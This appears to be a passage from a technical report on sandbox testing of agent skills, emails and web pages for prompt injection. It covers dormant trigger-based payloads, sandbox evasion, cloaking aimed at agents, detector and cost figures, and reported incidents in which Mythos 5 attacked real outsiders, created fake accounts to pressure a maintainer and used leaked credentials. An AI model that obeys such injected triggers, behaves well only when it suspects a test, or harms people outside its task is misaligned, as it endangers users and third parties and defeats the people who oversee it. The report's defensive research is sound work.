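False alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose each run has a 2% chance of wrongly showing harm from a harmless item. If the tester flags an item after any alarm in 14 runs, the chance of wrongly flagging it is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. Requiring two alarms lowers that figure but also catches fewer attacks, which takes still more runs to correct:

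| Runs | Alarms needed to flag | Payloads caught (p = 0.2) | Harmless items flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 14 | 1 | 96% | 25% |
| 14 | 2 | 80% | 3% |
| 22 | 2 | 95% | 7% |

A single alarm is sometimes enough. If a decoy contract turns up in a message to a stranger, that is strong evidence that the agent sent it. Counting alarms makes more sense for ambiguous signs, such as contact with an unfamiliar server.

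By the same formula, a few clean runs rule out only payloads that fire often. At 95% confidence, one clean run rules out only payloads that fire more than 95% of the time, and 14 clean runs rule out those that fire more than about 19% of the time. Ruling out a payload that fires in 1% of runs takes 299 clean runs. An attacker who sends such a payload to 1,000 similar agents can expect it to fire in about ten of them.

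### Runs that fail for the same reason

The formula assumes that each run is a separate chance for the payload to fire. This is reasonable when only the model's random choice of actions varies between runs, but wrong when every run lacks something the payload needs. For example, if a skill steals data only after connecting to a cloud account, 14 runs without an account are no more likely to reveal the theft than one.

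Suppose a tester runs each skill in a malicious collection once, and 20% of the runs show harm. If every skill shows harm 20% of the time, running each one 14 times will catch 96% of them. But the same 20% could come from a collection in which half the skills show harm 40% of the time and the other half never do in the sandbox, because they need a key that it lacks. In that case, 14 runs each will catch almost all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of the collection.

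More generally, if the sandbox meets the needs of a share c of the malicious items, and each of those fires with probability p per run, the share caught is

c · [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

This can never exceed c, however many times the tester repeats the run. To catch the rest, the tester has to change the setup, for example by supplying the missing key, assigning another task or using another model.

False alarms can also recur on the same items across runs. A harmless skill that contacts an unlisted update server will do so nearly every time. If the same 2% of harmless skills set off the alarm in every run, 14 runs still flag only 2%, compared with 25% if the errors were independent. The real figure will usually be between the two, and a tester can find it only by repeating runs on known harmless items.

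### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently because it suspects that its surroundings are artificial. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this after an incident in July 2026. During a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) and the accompanying technical report recount that the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

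In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded whether they attacked outsiders. Another model made up the results of every tool call, so nothing could reach the real internet. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for each of the other models.

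A model may attack more readily than it would in real use if it thinks the victims are simulated, or behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its conduct. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, tried this in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended, in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect such a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real.

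None of these experiments involved prompt injection, but the same problem could affect a detonation. An agent that suspects a test might ignore a malicious email that it would normally obey, or it might take less care and obey one because nothing seems to be at stake.

Asking an agent what it would do can't replace running it. In a replay of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added facts to Mythos 5's notes that made clear the maintainer was a real person who wasn't part of the exercise. With 16 such additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm, although the gap between their answers and actions shrank or disappeared for some of them when the researchers reworded the question.

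A tester can't discard every run in which the agent mentions a simulation, because agents also mention simulations in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this happens in the company's internal traffic. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

A sandbox run can predict a real one better if the sandbox is more realistic. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, reports that none of the tested models could reliably tell the test setup's recorded runs from real ones. That paper appeared in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that sandboxes need to be increasingly realistic.

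### Realism against containment

The simplest way to make a sandbox realistic is to connect it to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute did this in the July exercise, and turned off some safety filters, to learn what the models were capable of. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Open access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

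In the four incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026, the testers meant to keep the models offline, but a configuration mistake left the internet connection open. An outside partner had built the exercises, and the instructions said there was no internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it.

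Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check whether they are dangerous. One of these scanners leaked its access credentials to the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. The company was testing suspect code by running it, as a skill sandbox does, but it mistakenly left working credentials where the code could reach them.

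Such failures can also go unnoticed. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in its first search, of about 141,000 run records, and found it in August while gathering records for an outside investigation. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. But a sandbox for suspect content exposes an agent to hostile instructions on purpose, and an agent made obedient on purpose is the most likely to carry them out. The barriers therefore have to hold whatever the agent does, and AISI concluded the same about its own test environments.

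An ordinary virtual machine may not be a strong enough barrier. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes an account of GPT 5.6-Cyber escaping from one, which attributes the escape to the large number of features an agent can attack. This risk matters most when the test agent is good at hacking, so a weaker model is safer to test with, regardless of how well it detects malicious content.

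Monitoring software can add protection, but its effectiveness depends partly on what it reads. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

A completely isolated sandbox protects outsiders but has the same problem as SkillDetonate, which lacked servers and keys. AISI's researchers invented every tool result so that any request could get an answer, but GPT-6 Astra usually recognised the answers as invented. Ji and colleagues propose a shared test environment with imitation network services and decoy credentials, like those malware analysts use.

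How much realism a test has to give up depends on the content. For the contracts email, a fake mail server that accepts the forwarded message is enough to expose the theft without the message leaving the sandbox. A skill that downloads the rest of its attack is harder to test, because only the attacker's server has the missing part. The tester has to either let the skill connect to that server or accept that the run will end before the harmful step.

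## Content that behaves well only while it is being tested

An attacker can write content that does harm only under conditions that occur in real use but not in the sandbox. For example, the note about the contracts folder could ask for the files only after the user has finished the day's email and signed off. A test agent that summarises the mailbox and stops would never reach that point, so the note would look harmless however often the tester repeated the run.

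### Four conditions a payload can wait for

| The payload waits for | Example | What an ordinary test lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the environment | A skill acts only on a machine with the name of a company server | The names, accounts and access rights of a real machine |
| A later time or turn | An email takes effect when the user ends the conversation | A second message from the user, or a later date |
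| A particular user or task | A document affects the agent only when it next creates a calendar event | That user or that task |
| A particular visitor | A website sends one page to a scanner and another to the live agent | The live agent's address, name and software |

One payload can combine several conditions. One of the 157 malicious skills confirmed in a study of 98,380 downloaded a second program only if it had administrator access, the machine's name suggested a live server and the time was outside working hours. Two others stayed inactive until they received a codeword.

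When the same researchers reviewed a sample of the skills their sandbox hadn't confirmed, 1.9% were attacks that store something in one session and run it in a later one. If that share holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed skills, the sandbox missed about 78 such attacks.

Agents that save notes between sessions make this kind of delay easy. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes attacks in which an outside document plants a rule in an agent's memory. The rule takes effect when the user later makes a harmless request. For instance, the next time the agent sends an email, it also copies the content to another account. A sandbox that starts every run from a clean copy would erase the rule before it took effect.

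### Conditions that the model evaluates

A program that waits for a date must contain code that checks the date, and an analyst can sometimes force the program past that check. In an email or a skill, the condition can be an ordinary sentence that the model evaluates. The attacker doesn't need to know how to program, and can use conditions that would be hard to code, such as whether the user seems to be in a hurry.

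Ji and colleagues warn that a malicious skill could ask the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox, and to behave well if it is. Some models would be good at detecting a sandbox. GPT-6 Astra, for example, usually recognised AISI's invented tool results. A skill could also ask the test agent to stop, to delay the harmful step or to carry out a harmless version of it. Ordinary malware can hide from a sandbox, but it can't persuade the sandbox to end the test. Ji and colleagues describe both threats but don't measure how often they work.

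A request to stop can also reveal an attack, because harmless skills rarely need one. If the agent obeys the request, the tester should record the run as inconclusive, as Zhao and colleagues do when an agent never reaches the suspected step.

### A study of trigger-based injections

*Defusing Explosive Prompts*, published in September 2026, tested whether agents are more likely to follow a malicious instruction if it is tied to a later event. The researchers wrote 896 pairs of attacks. The attacks in each pair shared a malicious goal and a document, but the plain version asked for the action immediately and the conditional version asked for it once a trigger appeared in a user message.

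Each test had two turns. In the first, the user gave the agent a harmless task, such as summarising email, and the agent read the document. In the second, the user sent a harmless message containing the trigger. An attack succeeded only if the agent made the harmful tool call, which then ran in AgentDojo's simulated environment.

| Model | Plain attacks that succeeded | Conditional attacks that succeeded | Conditional attacks that fired in the first turn |
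|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Adding a condition made the attacks more successful on every model tested, though none is a current frontier model. The extra turn doesn't explain the difference, because the plain attacks also had two turns and never succeeded in the second. The researchers suggest that a conditional instruction seems to add to the user's request, while a plain one seems to override it, and models have learned to refuse overrides.

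The last column shows that a sandbox test using Grok-4.20 as the agent and stopping after the first task would have exposed fewer than one in 100 of the attacks that eventually worked. Llama 3.1 8B often acted before the trigger arrived, so a model that is bad at following conditions may expose some dormant payloads by accident.

Closing remarks such as "thanks" and "bye" were the most effective triggers. On Grok-4.20, 59.6% of the attacks that waited for a closing remark succeeded, compared with 19.3% of those that waited for words asking the agent to do a task. Users are also unlikely to be watching the agent closely at that point. A tester could check for these attacks with little extra work by ending every run with a few common closing remarks.

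The researchers then tested nine production agents. Eight were coding agents, including OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, and the ninth was Google Assistant. They put each attack in the introductory file of a code repository. The user asked the agent to download and read the repository, then sent a harmless follow-up containing the trigger. The attacks on the coding agents were meant to make them send planted data to a server the researchers controlled.

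Each agent faced 30 conditional and 30 plain attacks. Depending on the agent, 43% to 83% of the conditional attacks succeeded, while at most 3% of the plain ones did. These rates are uncertain because the samples are small. Codex had the lowest rate for conditional attacks, 43%, but its true rate could be from 27% to 61%. Many of the agents ran on small or fast models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might resist better. A more skilful plain attack could also narrow the gap between the two kinds of attack.

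The study covers only triggers that arrive in the user's next message. The researchers argue that attackers could also wait for a particular person, a date or a sensitive task, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test whether a payload survives a long conversation.

### Reading what a single run would miss

A dormant payload does nothing at first, but its text is there from the start. A detector that reads the text can therefore find a payload that would not show up in a single run.

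Existing detectors often miss conditional attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught about half of those in short documents, but only 17.6% of the malicious tool results that an agent received while working. The researchers blame the detector's training data, which didn't include attacks of this kind.

They therefore trained their own detector, DeFuse, on 7,844 texts, half of them real emails and half generated conditional attacks. DeFuse divides a document into overlapping 15-word windows, scores each one and gives the document the highest score.

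The researchers tested DeFuse on recorded runs of an agent using Llama 3.3 70B, in which 34.3% of conditional attacks succeeded without a defence. They counted an attack as blocked if DeFuse flagged anything the agent had read. With DeFuse, the success rate fell to 3.0% when the limit on false positives was 5%, but was 25.8% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining Prompt Guard 2 on conditional attacks brought the success rate down to 7.5% at a target of 1% false positives. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the training data rather than DeFuse's design.

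Long documents are a problem for DeFuse because every window is another chance of a false alarm. If DeFuse has an independent 1% chance of flagging each harmless window, a 2,000-word document with 402 windows has a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on emails, DeFuse flagged 46.0% of full-length Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of long government reports. The threshold therefore has to rise with the length of the text.

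DeFuse caught 88.0% of attacks whose sentence patterns, triggers and payload wording weren't in its training data, at a false-positive rate of 4.7%. The researchers kept only the wording separate between training and test data, not the attackers' goals, so this doesn't show how DeFuse would handle a new kind of goal. They also didn't test it against an attacker who rewrites the condition to avoid detection. Their harmless documents were mostly ordinary emails, articles and web pages. Skills contain many legitimate conditional instructions, such as a step to follow when the user wants a PDF, so false alarms could be much more common there.

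A scanner that reads content can't detect harmful text it never receives. A packed skill creates its real instructions while it runs, and a website can send the scanner a different page from the one it sends the agent.

### Websites that recognise the visitor

A website can distinguish visitors by their internet address, the name their software declares and technical details of the browser. *A Whole New World* (2025) notes that malicious sites have long used such details for cloaking, which means showing different content to different visitors. A site could use the same technique to tell a scanner from an agent, or an agent from its user.

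Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how popular sites treat agents. They fetched each page under 15 declared identities, including ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it opens a page for someone, and three times as an ordinary Chrome browser. They counted only differences larger than the page's normal variation, because adverts and headlines change between any two visits. This method found 97% of the differences planted on test pages.

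Of 4,705 sites, 21.2% refused a visitor identified as ChatGPT-User and 4.6% sent it altered content. Most of the alterations were probably unrelated to AI, since an unknown bot received altered content from 2.9% of sites. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive. Three offered documentation or an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI agents a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which neither browsers nor Google's search crawler received.

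Deceptive cloaking against agents therefore seems rare on popular sites, but this is weak evidence about a page that an attacker builds for one target. Chen and colleagues also couldn't send their own requests from an AI company's IP addresses, so their survey would miss content that a site shows only to those addresses.

The address a request comes from can greatly affect the response. Anthropic's real fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages that had blocked the researchers' imitation of it, though both declared the same name. A scanner that copies only an agent's name may therefore get a different response than the agent would, even from an honest site.

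### Countermeasures and their gaps

| Countermeasure | What it addresses | Evidence on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Varied and realistic sandboxes | Environment | Proposal only |
| Repeated runs with different tasks | Task or turn | In use, but with no measurement of its effect on evasion |
| A test agent that follows every branch | Conditions written in the content | Proposal only |
| Giving the agent instructions that appear during the run | Packed skills | Raised detection from 30.0% to 95.3% |
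| Reading for conditional instructions | Triggers in the text | Measured on recorded agent runs |
| Fetching from the live agent's address | Visitor | Measured on access to pages, not on hostile content |
| Comparing the agent's copy of a page with a browser's | Visitor | Measured on planted differences |
| Checking that a skill hasn't changed since its test | Later changes | Proposal only |
| Checking each action in live use | All four conditions | Measured mainly on immediate attacks |

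Ji and colleagues suggest making sandboxes more varied and realistic, but the tester still has to guess which features matter. A marketplace could easily miss a payload aimed at one customer's machines.

The researchers who confirmed the 157 malicious skills took some steps in this direction. They planted fake keys under commonly used names and had a language model write typical, unusual and adversarial requests for each skill. Their paper says an appendix covers countermeasures to sandbox evasion, but the appendix describes only an ordinary container with monitoring tools and the fake keys. It describes no attempt to disguise the container, and the researchers acknowledge that a skill could recognise it from its files or timing. Many triggers in their sample stayed inactive, which suggests that these steps left most conditions unmet. The researchers recommend longer monitoring under more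 varied conditions.

Trying more tasks quickly becomes impractical. Ten tasks, five closing remarks and four types of user make 200 combinations. If a payload fires a third of the time when its condition is met, a tester needs eight runs of each combination for a 95% chance of seeing it, or 1,600 runs for a single email. Even then, the payload's condition might not be among the combinations tested.

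Reading the content first can greatly narrow the search. DeFuse identifies the window of text that looks suspicious, so a tester could find the condition there and run the agent under it. Zhao and colleagues similarly use static analysis to choose a task for each skill. This approach would fail if the attacker hid the condition or the detector overlooked it.

An agent trained to follow every branch would not need to wait for the right user or date. But a request to stop the test is also an instruction, so the training would have to make an exception for such requests. The agent would also raise the same false alarms as any obedient agent, and it couldn't supply a missing password or server.

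For websites, the scanner can use the same fetching service as the live agent. This isn't always possible, because some agents browse from the user's own computer. Even when it is, the page could change between the scan and the visit. A simpler solution is to scan the copy the agent has just fetched, before the model reads it. Chen and colleagues also recommend fetching the page as a browser and flagging text that appears only in the agent's copy. Their comparison covers only text, so it would miss a change made only to an image. It also can't help if the attacker shows everyone the same malicious page.

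A marketplace can also record a digital fingerprint of a skill's files when it tests them, and the agent's software can check the files against that fingerprint before each use. Ji and colleagues propose this for packed skills, which change their own files when they unpack. The check would also block skills that update themselves for legitimate reasons. It would miss a skill that is set to cause harm after a certain date without changing its files, or one whose harmful behavior went undetected in the original test.

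An advantage of checking in live use is that the real condition has already been met when the agent proposes the harmful action. But the checks still have to track where earlier text came from. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* tested Meta-SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. It resisted every plain attack but carried out 11.8% of the conditional ones, always in the turn when the trigger arrived. By then, the payload was part of the conversation history, which the model treated as trusted.

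The design of a re-execution check also matters here. MELON's second run hides the user's messages, which would remove the trigger. The second run might then do nothing, and MELON would let the harmful call through because no call in the second run matched it. AttriGuard keeps the user's messages and weakens the untrusted text, so it should have a better chance of blocking the call. The September study tested neither method.

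## Cost, error rates at scale and where each check fits

Testing content under more conditions takes more runs, and each run uses time and tokens. Each run can also raise a false alarm, and when malicious items are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections.

### What one check costs

The times below come from three research papers and a small firm's scan of the skills and plugins its agents load. Ji and colleagues timed SkillDetonate, Cisco's scanner and a plain LLM judge. *The Devil Wears Markdown* gives times for the group of language models that decides its verdicts. He and colleagues timed whole agent tasks with each defence running. Alfred and Bob (2026) ran their firm's scan using NVIDIA's SkillSpector with its language model turned off, and describe it in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*.

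| Check | Time | Tokens | What the figures leave out |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| **Per skill** | | | |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 3.5 s | None | Human review |
| Cisco scanner | 21 s | 5,600 | Human review |
| LLM judge | 38 s | 2,600 | Human review |
| SkillDetonate | 153 s | 14,100 | Repeat runs, human review |
| Group of reasoning models | 109 s (median) | Not reported | Static scan, and a sandbox run of up to 300 s |
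| **Per agent task (Gemini / Llama)** | | | |
| No defence | 11.5 / 14.2 s | 12,735 / 23,237 | |
| PromptGuard | 10.1 / 13.0 s | 11,161 / 24,231 | Attack-free tasks |
| PromptArmor | 21.1 / 17.7 s | 6,937 / 19,384 | Attack-free tasks, helper model's tokens |
| MELON | 16.6 / 29.5 s | 12,180 / 42,839 | Attack-free tasks |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 / 41.2 s | 13,575 / 46,384 | Attack-free tasks, helper model's tokens |

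SkillDetonate's time is for a single run. Fourteen runs would give a 96% chance of catching a payload that fires one time in five, but would take about 36 minutes per skill if done one after another.

The reasoning models ran on eight A100 GPUs, and one skill in twenty took longer than 434 seconds. Sandbox evidence may make up for some of the time it takes to collect by shortening this stage. The models took a median of 320 seconds with only the skill's content and 89 seconds when they also had the sandbox record, perhaps because the system stops early when the evidence is strong.

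He et al. took all their measurements while the agent was under attack, which favours defences that cut a run short. MELON is one of these, so it probably adds more time to ordinary work than it did in these tests. AttriGuard nearly tripled the time on both models. It doubled the agent's token use on Llama but barely changed it on Gemini, because the undefended Gemini agent spent many tokens carrying out the attacker's task.

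The token cost depends on the model. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a SkillDetonate run costs 1.4 cents, Cisco's scan about half a cent and the LLM judge about a quarter of a cent. At $10 per million, the SkillDetonate run costs 14 cents. Renting the sandbox machine is extra.

### Detonating a whole marketplace

Liu and colleagues confirmed that 157 of 98,380 skills, or 0.16%, were malicious. Ji and colleagues measured 87% recall and a 2% false-positive rate for SkillDetonate. At those rates, a marketplace that ran it on all 98,380 skills would catch about 137 of the malicious ones but also flag about 1,964 harmless ones.

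Suppose a static filter first selects 4,287 suspicious skills, as Liu and colleagues' filter did, and the marketplace runs only those in the sandbox. If the filter misses no malicious skills, the sandbox still catches 137 but raises only 83 false alarms.

| | Detonate everything | Filter first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skills detonated | 98,380 | 4,287 |
| Malicious skills caught | 137 | 137 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,964 | 83 |
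| Precision | 6.5% | 62% |
| Sandbox hours | 4,181 | 182 |
| Tokens | 1.39 billion | 60 million |

Precision improves because malicious skills are less rare in the filtered group. An alarm from a detector with recall r and false-positive rate f multiplies the odds that an item is malicious by r/f:

odds after an alarm = (malicious items / harmless items) × (r / f)

Here, r/f is 0.87/0.02, or 43.5. In the full collection, the odds start at 157 to 98,223, and an alarm raises them to only about 0.07 to 1. After filtering, they start at 157 to 4,130, and an alarm raises them to about 1.65 to 1. Without a filter, the sandbox would need a false-positive rate of about 0.14% for even half of its alarms to be real.

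The filter also adds time. SkillSpector takes 3.5 seconds per skill, or 96 hours for the full collection, which brings the total with sandbox runs to 278 hours. The Cisco scanner takes 21 seconds per skill, or 574 hours, about three times as long as the sandbox runs that follow. The total is then 756 hours, still less than a fifth of the time needed to run every skill in the sandbox.

Human review is likely to be a bigger problem than machine time. A hundred sandboxes could detonate the full collection in about 42 hours, using $1,400 of tokens at the illustrative price. Assuming a reviewer needs 20 minutes per alarm, the 2,101 alarms would take 700 hours to review, and the 220 left after filtering would take 73 hours.

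Marketplaces are also growing quickly. In a later 2026 count, Liu and colleagues found 12.6 times as many skills as in their January collection. At the same 2% rate, detonating all of them without a filter would produce about 24,800 false alarms.

Even a small collection can create a lot of review work. SkillSpector raised 276 high or critical findings on Alfred and Bob's 107 skills, plugins and groups of settings files. They read all 276 and found nothing malicious. They separately counted another 5,174 high-severity alerts, all from one rule that reacted to ordinary software components.

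### What the example assumes

The filter misses nothing in this example because Liu and colleagues looked for malicious skills only among those it selected. They did examine a random sample of the other 94,093 skills to assemble 150 harmless ones for a test, replacing 12 on which the two reviewers disagreed. Even if all 150 skills in a random sample were harmless, up to about 2% of the rest, or roughly 1,900 skills, could be malicious.

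The marketplace might not notice such a failure. If the filter had missed 157 more malicious skills, the system would have caught only 44% of the total, but the sandbox would have raised the same alarms with the same 62% precision.

The 2% false-positive rate may not hold after filtering, because Ji and colleagues measured it on a small set of benchmark skills, while the filter selects the harmless skills that look most suspicious. In Liu and colleagues' sandbox, 605 (14.6%) of the 4,130 candidates they didn't confirm as malicious set off an alarm. At that rate, precision after filtering would be 18%.

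SkillDetonate should do better than that because its data tracking prevents many false alarms. Still, 62% is close to a best case.

The 87% recall applies to skills whose effects could appear in a sandbox. Recall is plausibly similar for the 157 skills, which had also misbehaved in a sandbox, but probably lower for dormant skills.

### When attackers get past the filter

Filtering saves so much because nearly 96% of skills never enter the sandbox. An attacker who makes a malicious skill look harmless to the filter therefore also avoids the sandbox.

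Suppose all 157 malicious skills were packed to hide the payload, and the filter caught 9.6% of them, as Cisco's scanner did in Ji and colleagues' test of packed skills. The filter would send only 15 to the sandbox, which would catch about 13. Running every skill in the sandbox would still catch about 137.

A skill that gets past scanners can reach many agents. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR built a harmless test skill that passed Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners and, according to AIR, reached 26,000 agents.

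Ji and colleagues recommend using static scanning as a lightweight pre-filter and relying on the sandbox for the main defence. How well this works depends on whether the filter can clear skills or only reject them. If it only rejects obvious malware and sends everything else to the sandbox, attackers gain little by evading it, but it also avoids few sandbox runs because so few skills are malicious. Letting the filter clear skills without a run avoids many more, but gives attackers a reason to evade it.

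A marketplace can limit this risk by sending anything the filter can't read to the sandbox. It can also set the filter to select more items. Each additional 1% of the collection that the filter selects adds about 42 sandbox hours and 20 false alarms.

Another option is to detonate a random sample of the skills that the filter clears, as Google's system did with web pages. A 10% sample would take about 400 hours and raise 188 false alarms. With 87% recall, it would have only an 8.7% chance of catching any particular malicious skill, but it would work much better against a large campaign. One publisher was responsible for 85 of Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills. If all 85 got past the filter, the chance of catching at least one would be

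1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.87)⁸⁵ > 99.9%

The skills shared 26 identical lines of text, so after catching one, the marketplace could search for the rest. An attacker who writes a single skill for a single company wouldn't leave repeated text to search for.

### Adding a check at each action

A third check can examine what the agent is about to do in real use and catch attacks that the filter and sandbox both missed.

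Suppose the filter catches 90% of malicious items, the sandbox catches 87% of those it receives, and the action check stops 90% of the attacks that remain. All of these rates except the sandbox's are invented. An item is blocked before use only if both the filter and the sandbox flag it, so those two stages catch 0.90 × 0.87, or 78%. The action check stops 90% of the other 22%, so the three stages together stop about 98%.

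If attackers learn to evade the filter and its recall falls to 10%, the first two stages catch only 9%. The total is still 91%, but nearly all of the protection now comes from the action check. The calculation assumes that the stages fail independently, but an action that looks reasonable in the sandbox may also look reasonable in live use.

The action check has to suit the content. MELON and AttriGuard treat outside instructions as suspect, so they work better for email and web pages than for skills. For a skill, rules about where private data may go and which programs may run are a better fit.

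False alarms are also more disruptive at this stage, because a wrongly blocked action interrupts someone's work, while a sandbox alarm on a new skill can wait for a reviewer. Checking only consequential actions, as CausalArmor does, reduces the interruptions and the added time.

### Skills, email and web pages

| Content | Time available | Can a verdict be reused? | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
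| Skill in a store | Minutes or hours | Yes, while its files stay the same | Static filter, detonation, human review |
| Incoming email | Seconds or a few minutes | Mainly for attachments and bulk mail | Classifier, detonation of suspicious messages, action checks |
| Web page opened during a task | A second or so | Rarely | Classifier on the fetched copy, action checks |

A skill store can use the slowest checks because it can test a skill once for all its users. It saves the verdict with a hash, or fingerprint, of the skill's files. If another user requests a skill with the same hash, the store can return the verdict immediately. For a skill that reaches 26,000 agents, a 153-second run averages about 6 milliseconds per agent.

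Reusing verdicts also repeats mistakes, since a wrong "harmless" verdict goes to every later user. Because any edit changes the hash, an attacker can force a new test by altering one character. A store that reuses verdicts only for identical files therefore needs a way to recognise near-copies that takes little compute.

Users can rely on hashes too. In *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a daily hash check of 60 skills, plugins and software packages that takes about six seconds. It reports any change, and they normally wait 14 days before trusting a changed item again. The check can't show that the original version was safe, but it limits how often they need a slower one.

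A mail gateway can hold most messages briefly, but a delay of several minutes would annoy someone waiting for a login code. Suppose a company receives 100,000 messages a day and a test agent takes 12 seconds to handle each one, about as long as an AgentDojo task takes without a defense. One run per message would keep 14 sandboxes busy around the clock and, at a 2% false-positive rate, produce about 2,000 false alarms a day.

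If a classifier selected the most suspicious 1% of messages, the gateway could run each one 14 times with only two sandboxes. The classifier would probably miss the note about the contracts folder, because the note reads like ordinary office business. The company would therefore still need a check when the agent tries to forward the folder.

There is even less time to check a web page that an agent opens during a task. If the agent reads 20 pages and waits 153 seconds for each, the checks add 51 minutes. Old verdicts are of limited use because pages change, so a fast classifier has to read the fetched copy. A slower check can wait until the agent proposes a consequential action.

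### What stores and vendors run in late 2026

ClawHub, the skill store for the OpenClaw agent, combines several checks that read the skill. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's audit page shows results from Tencent's A.I.G scanner, SkillSpector and ClawHub's own risk analysis. The risk analysis checks whether a skill's description, requested access and contents are consistent with each other. A skill can have powerful capabilities if users would expect them and the publisher discloses them.

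OpenClaw's list of evidence for this analysis includes the skill's instructions and files, its declared permissions, scanner findings and information from the publisher, but no record of an agent using the skill. ClawHub does reject some content that its tools can't inspect. According to OpenClaw, it rejects skills that contain compiled Python files because A.I.G can't read them, and will do so until Tencent fixes the problem.

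ClawHub reuses VirusTotal's verdicts. According to OpenClaw, if VirusTotal has already analysed an identical package with its language model, VirusTotal returns the existing result immediately. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the package, and a tool built on Google's Gemini reads the instructions and any scripts they refer to. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the tool considers benign and puts a warning on suspicious ones. Its documentation describes VirusTotal's findings as additional evidence that doesn't replace the store's own analysis.

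OpenClaw's *API and trust* lists "pending" and "held" among the possible states of a new release, so the store already has a way to make a skill wait. OpenClaw also publishes its scanning software, which *ClawScan* (2026) describes as a program that runs one or more scanners, keeps their evidence and can pass it to a judge. This is a staged combination, but *ClawScan* describes no test run by an agent.

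VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 submitted skills. Detonating all of them at SkillDetonate's speed would take about 1,525 sandbox hours.

Anthropic also has Claude review third-party skills and plugins when someone uploads or edits them, before they can run in the customer's organisation (*Get started with skill and plugin scanning*). The service is available only on Enterprise plans. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) dates its launch to August 2026 and criticises the restriction because an Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats. Smaller companies can use the add-on marketplace, but Anthropic tells them to inspect the code themselves.

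Permiso Security's SandyClaw runs skills and keeps a searchable database of past verdicts. Agents can also submit a skill for testing before they install it. Permiso reports that one Fortune 500 customer uses this feature to test every skill in its internal collection. Detonation suits a company's own collection because the collection is much smaller than a public marketplace and the company knows which agents its employees use and for what tasks.
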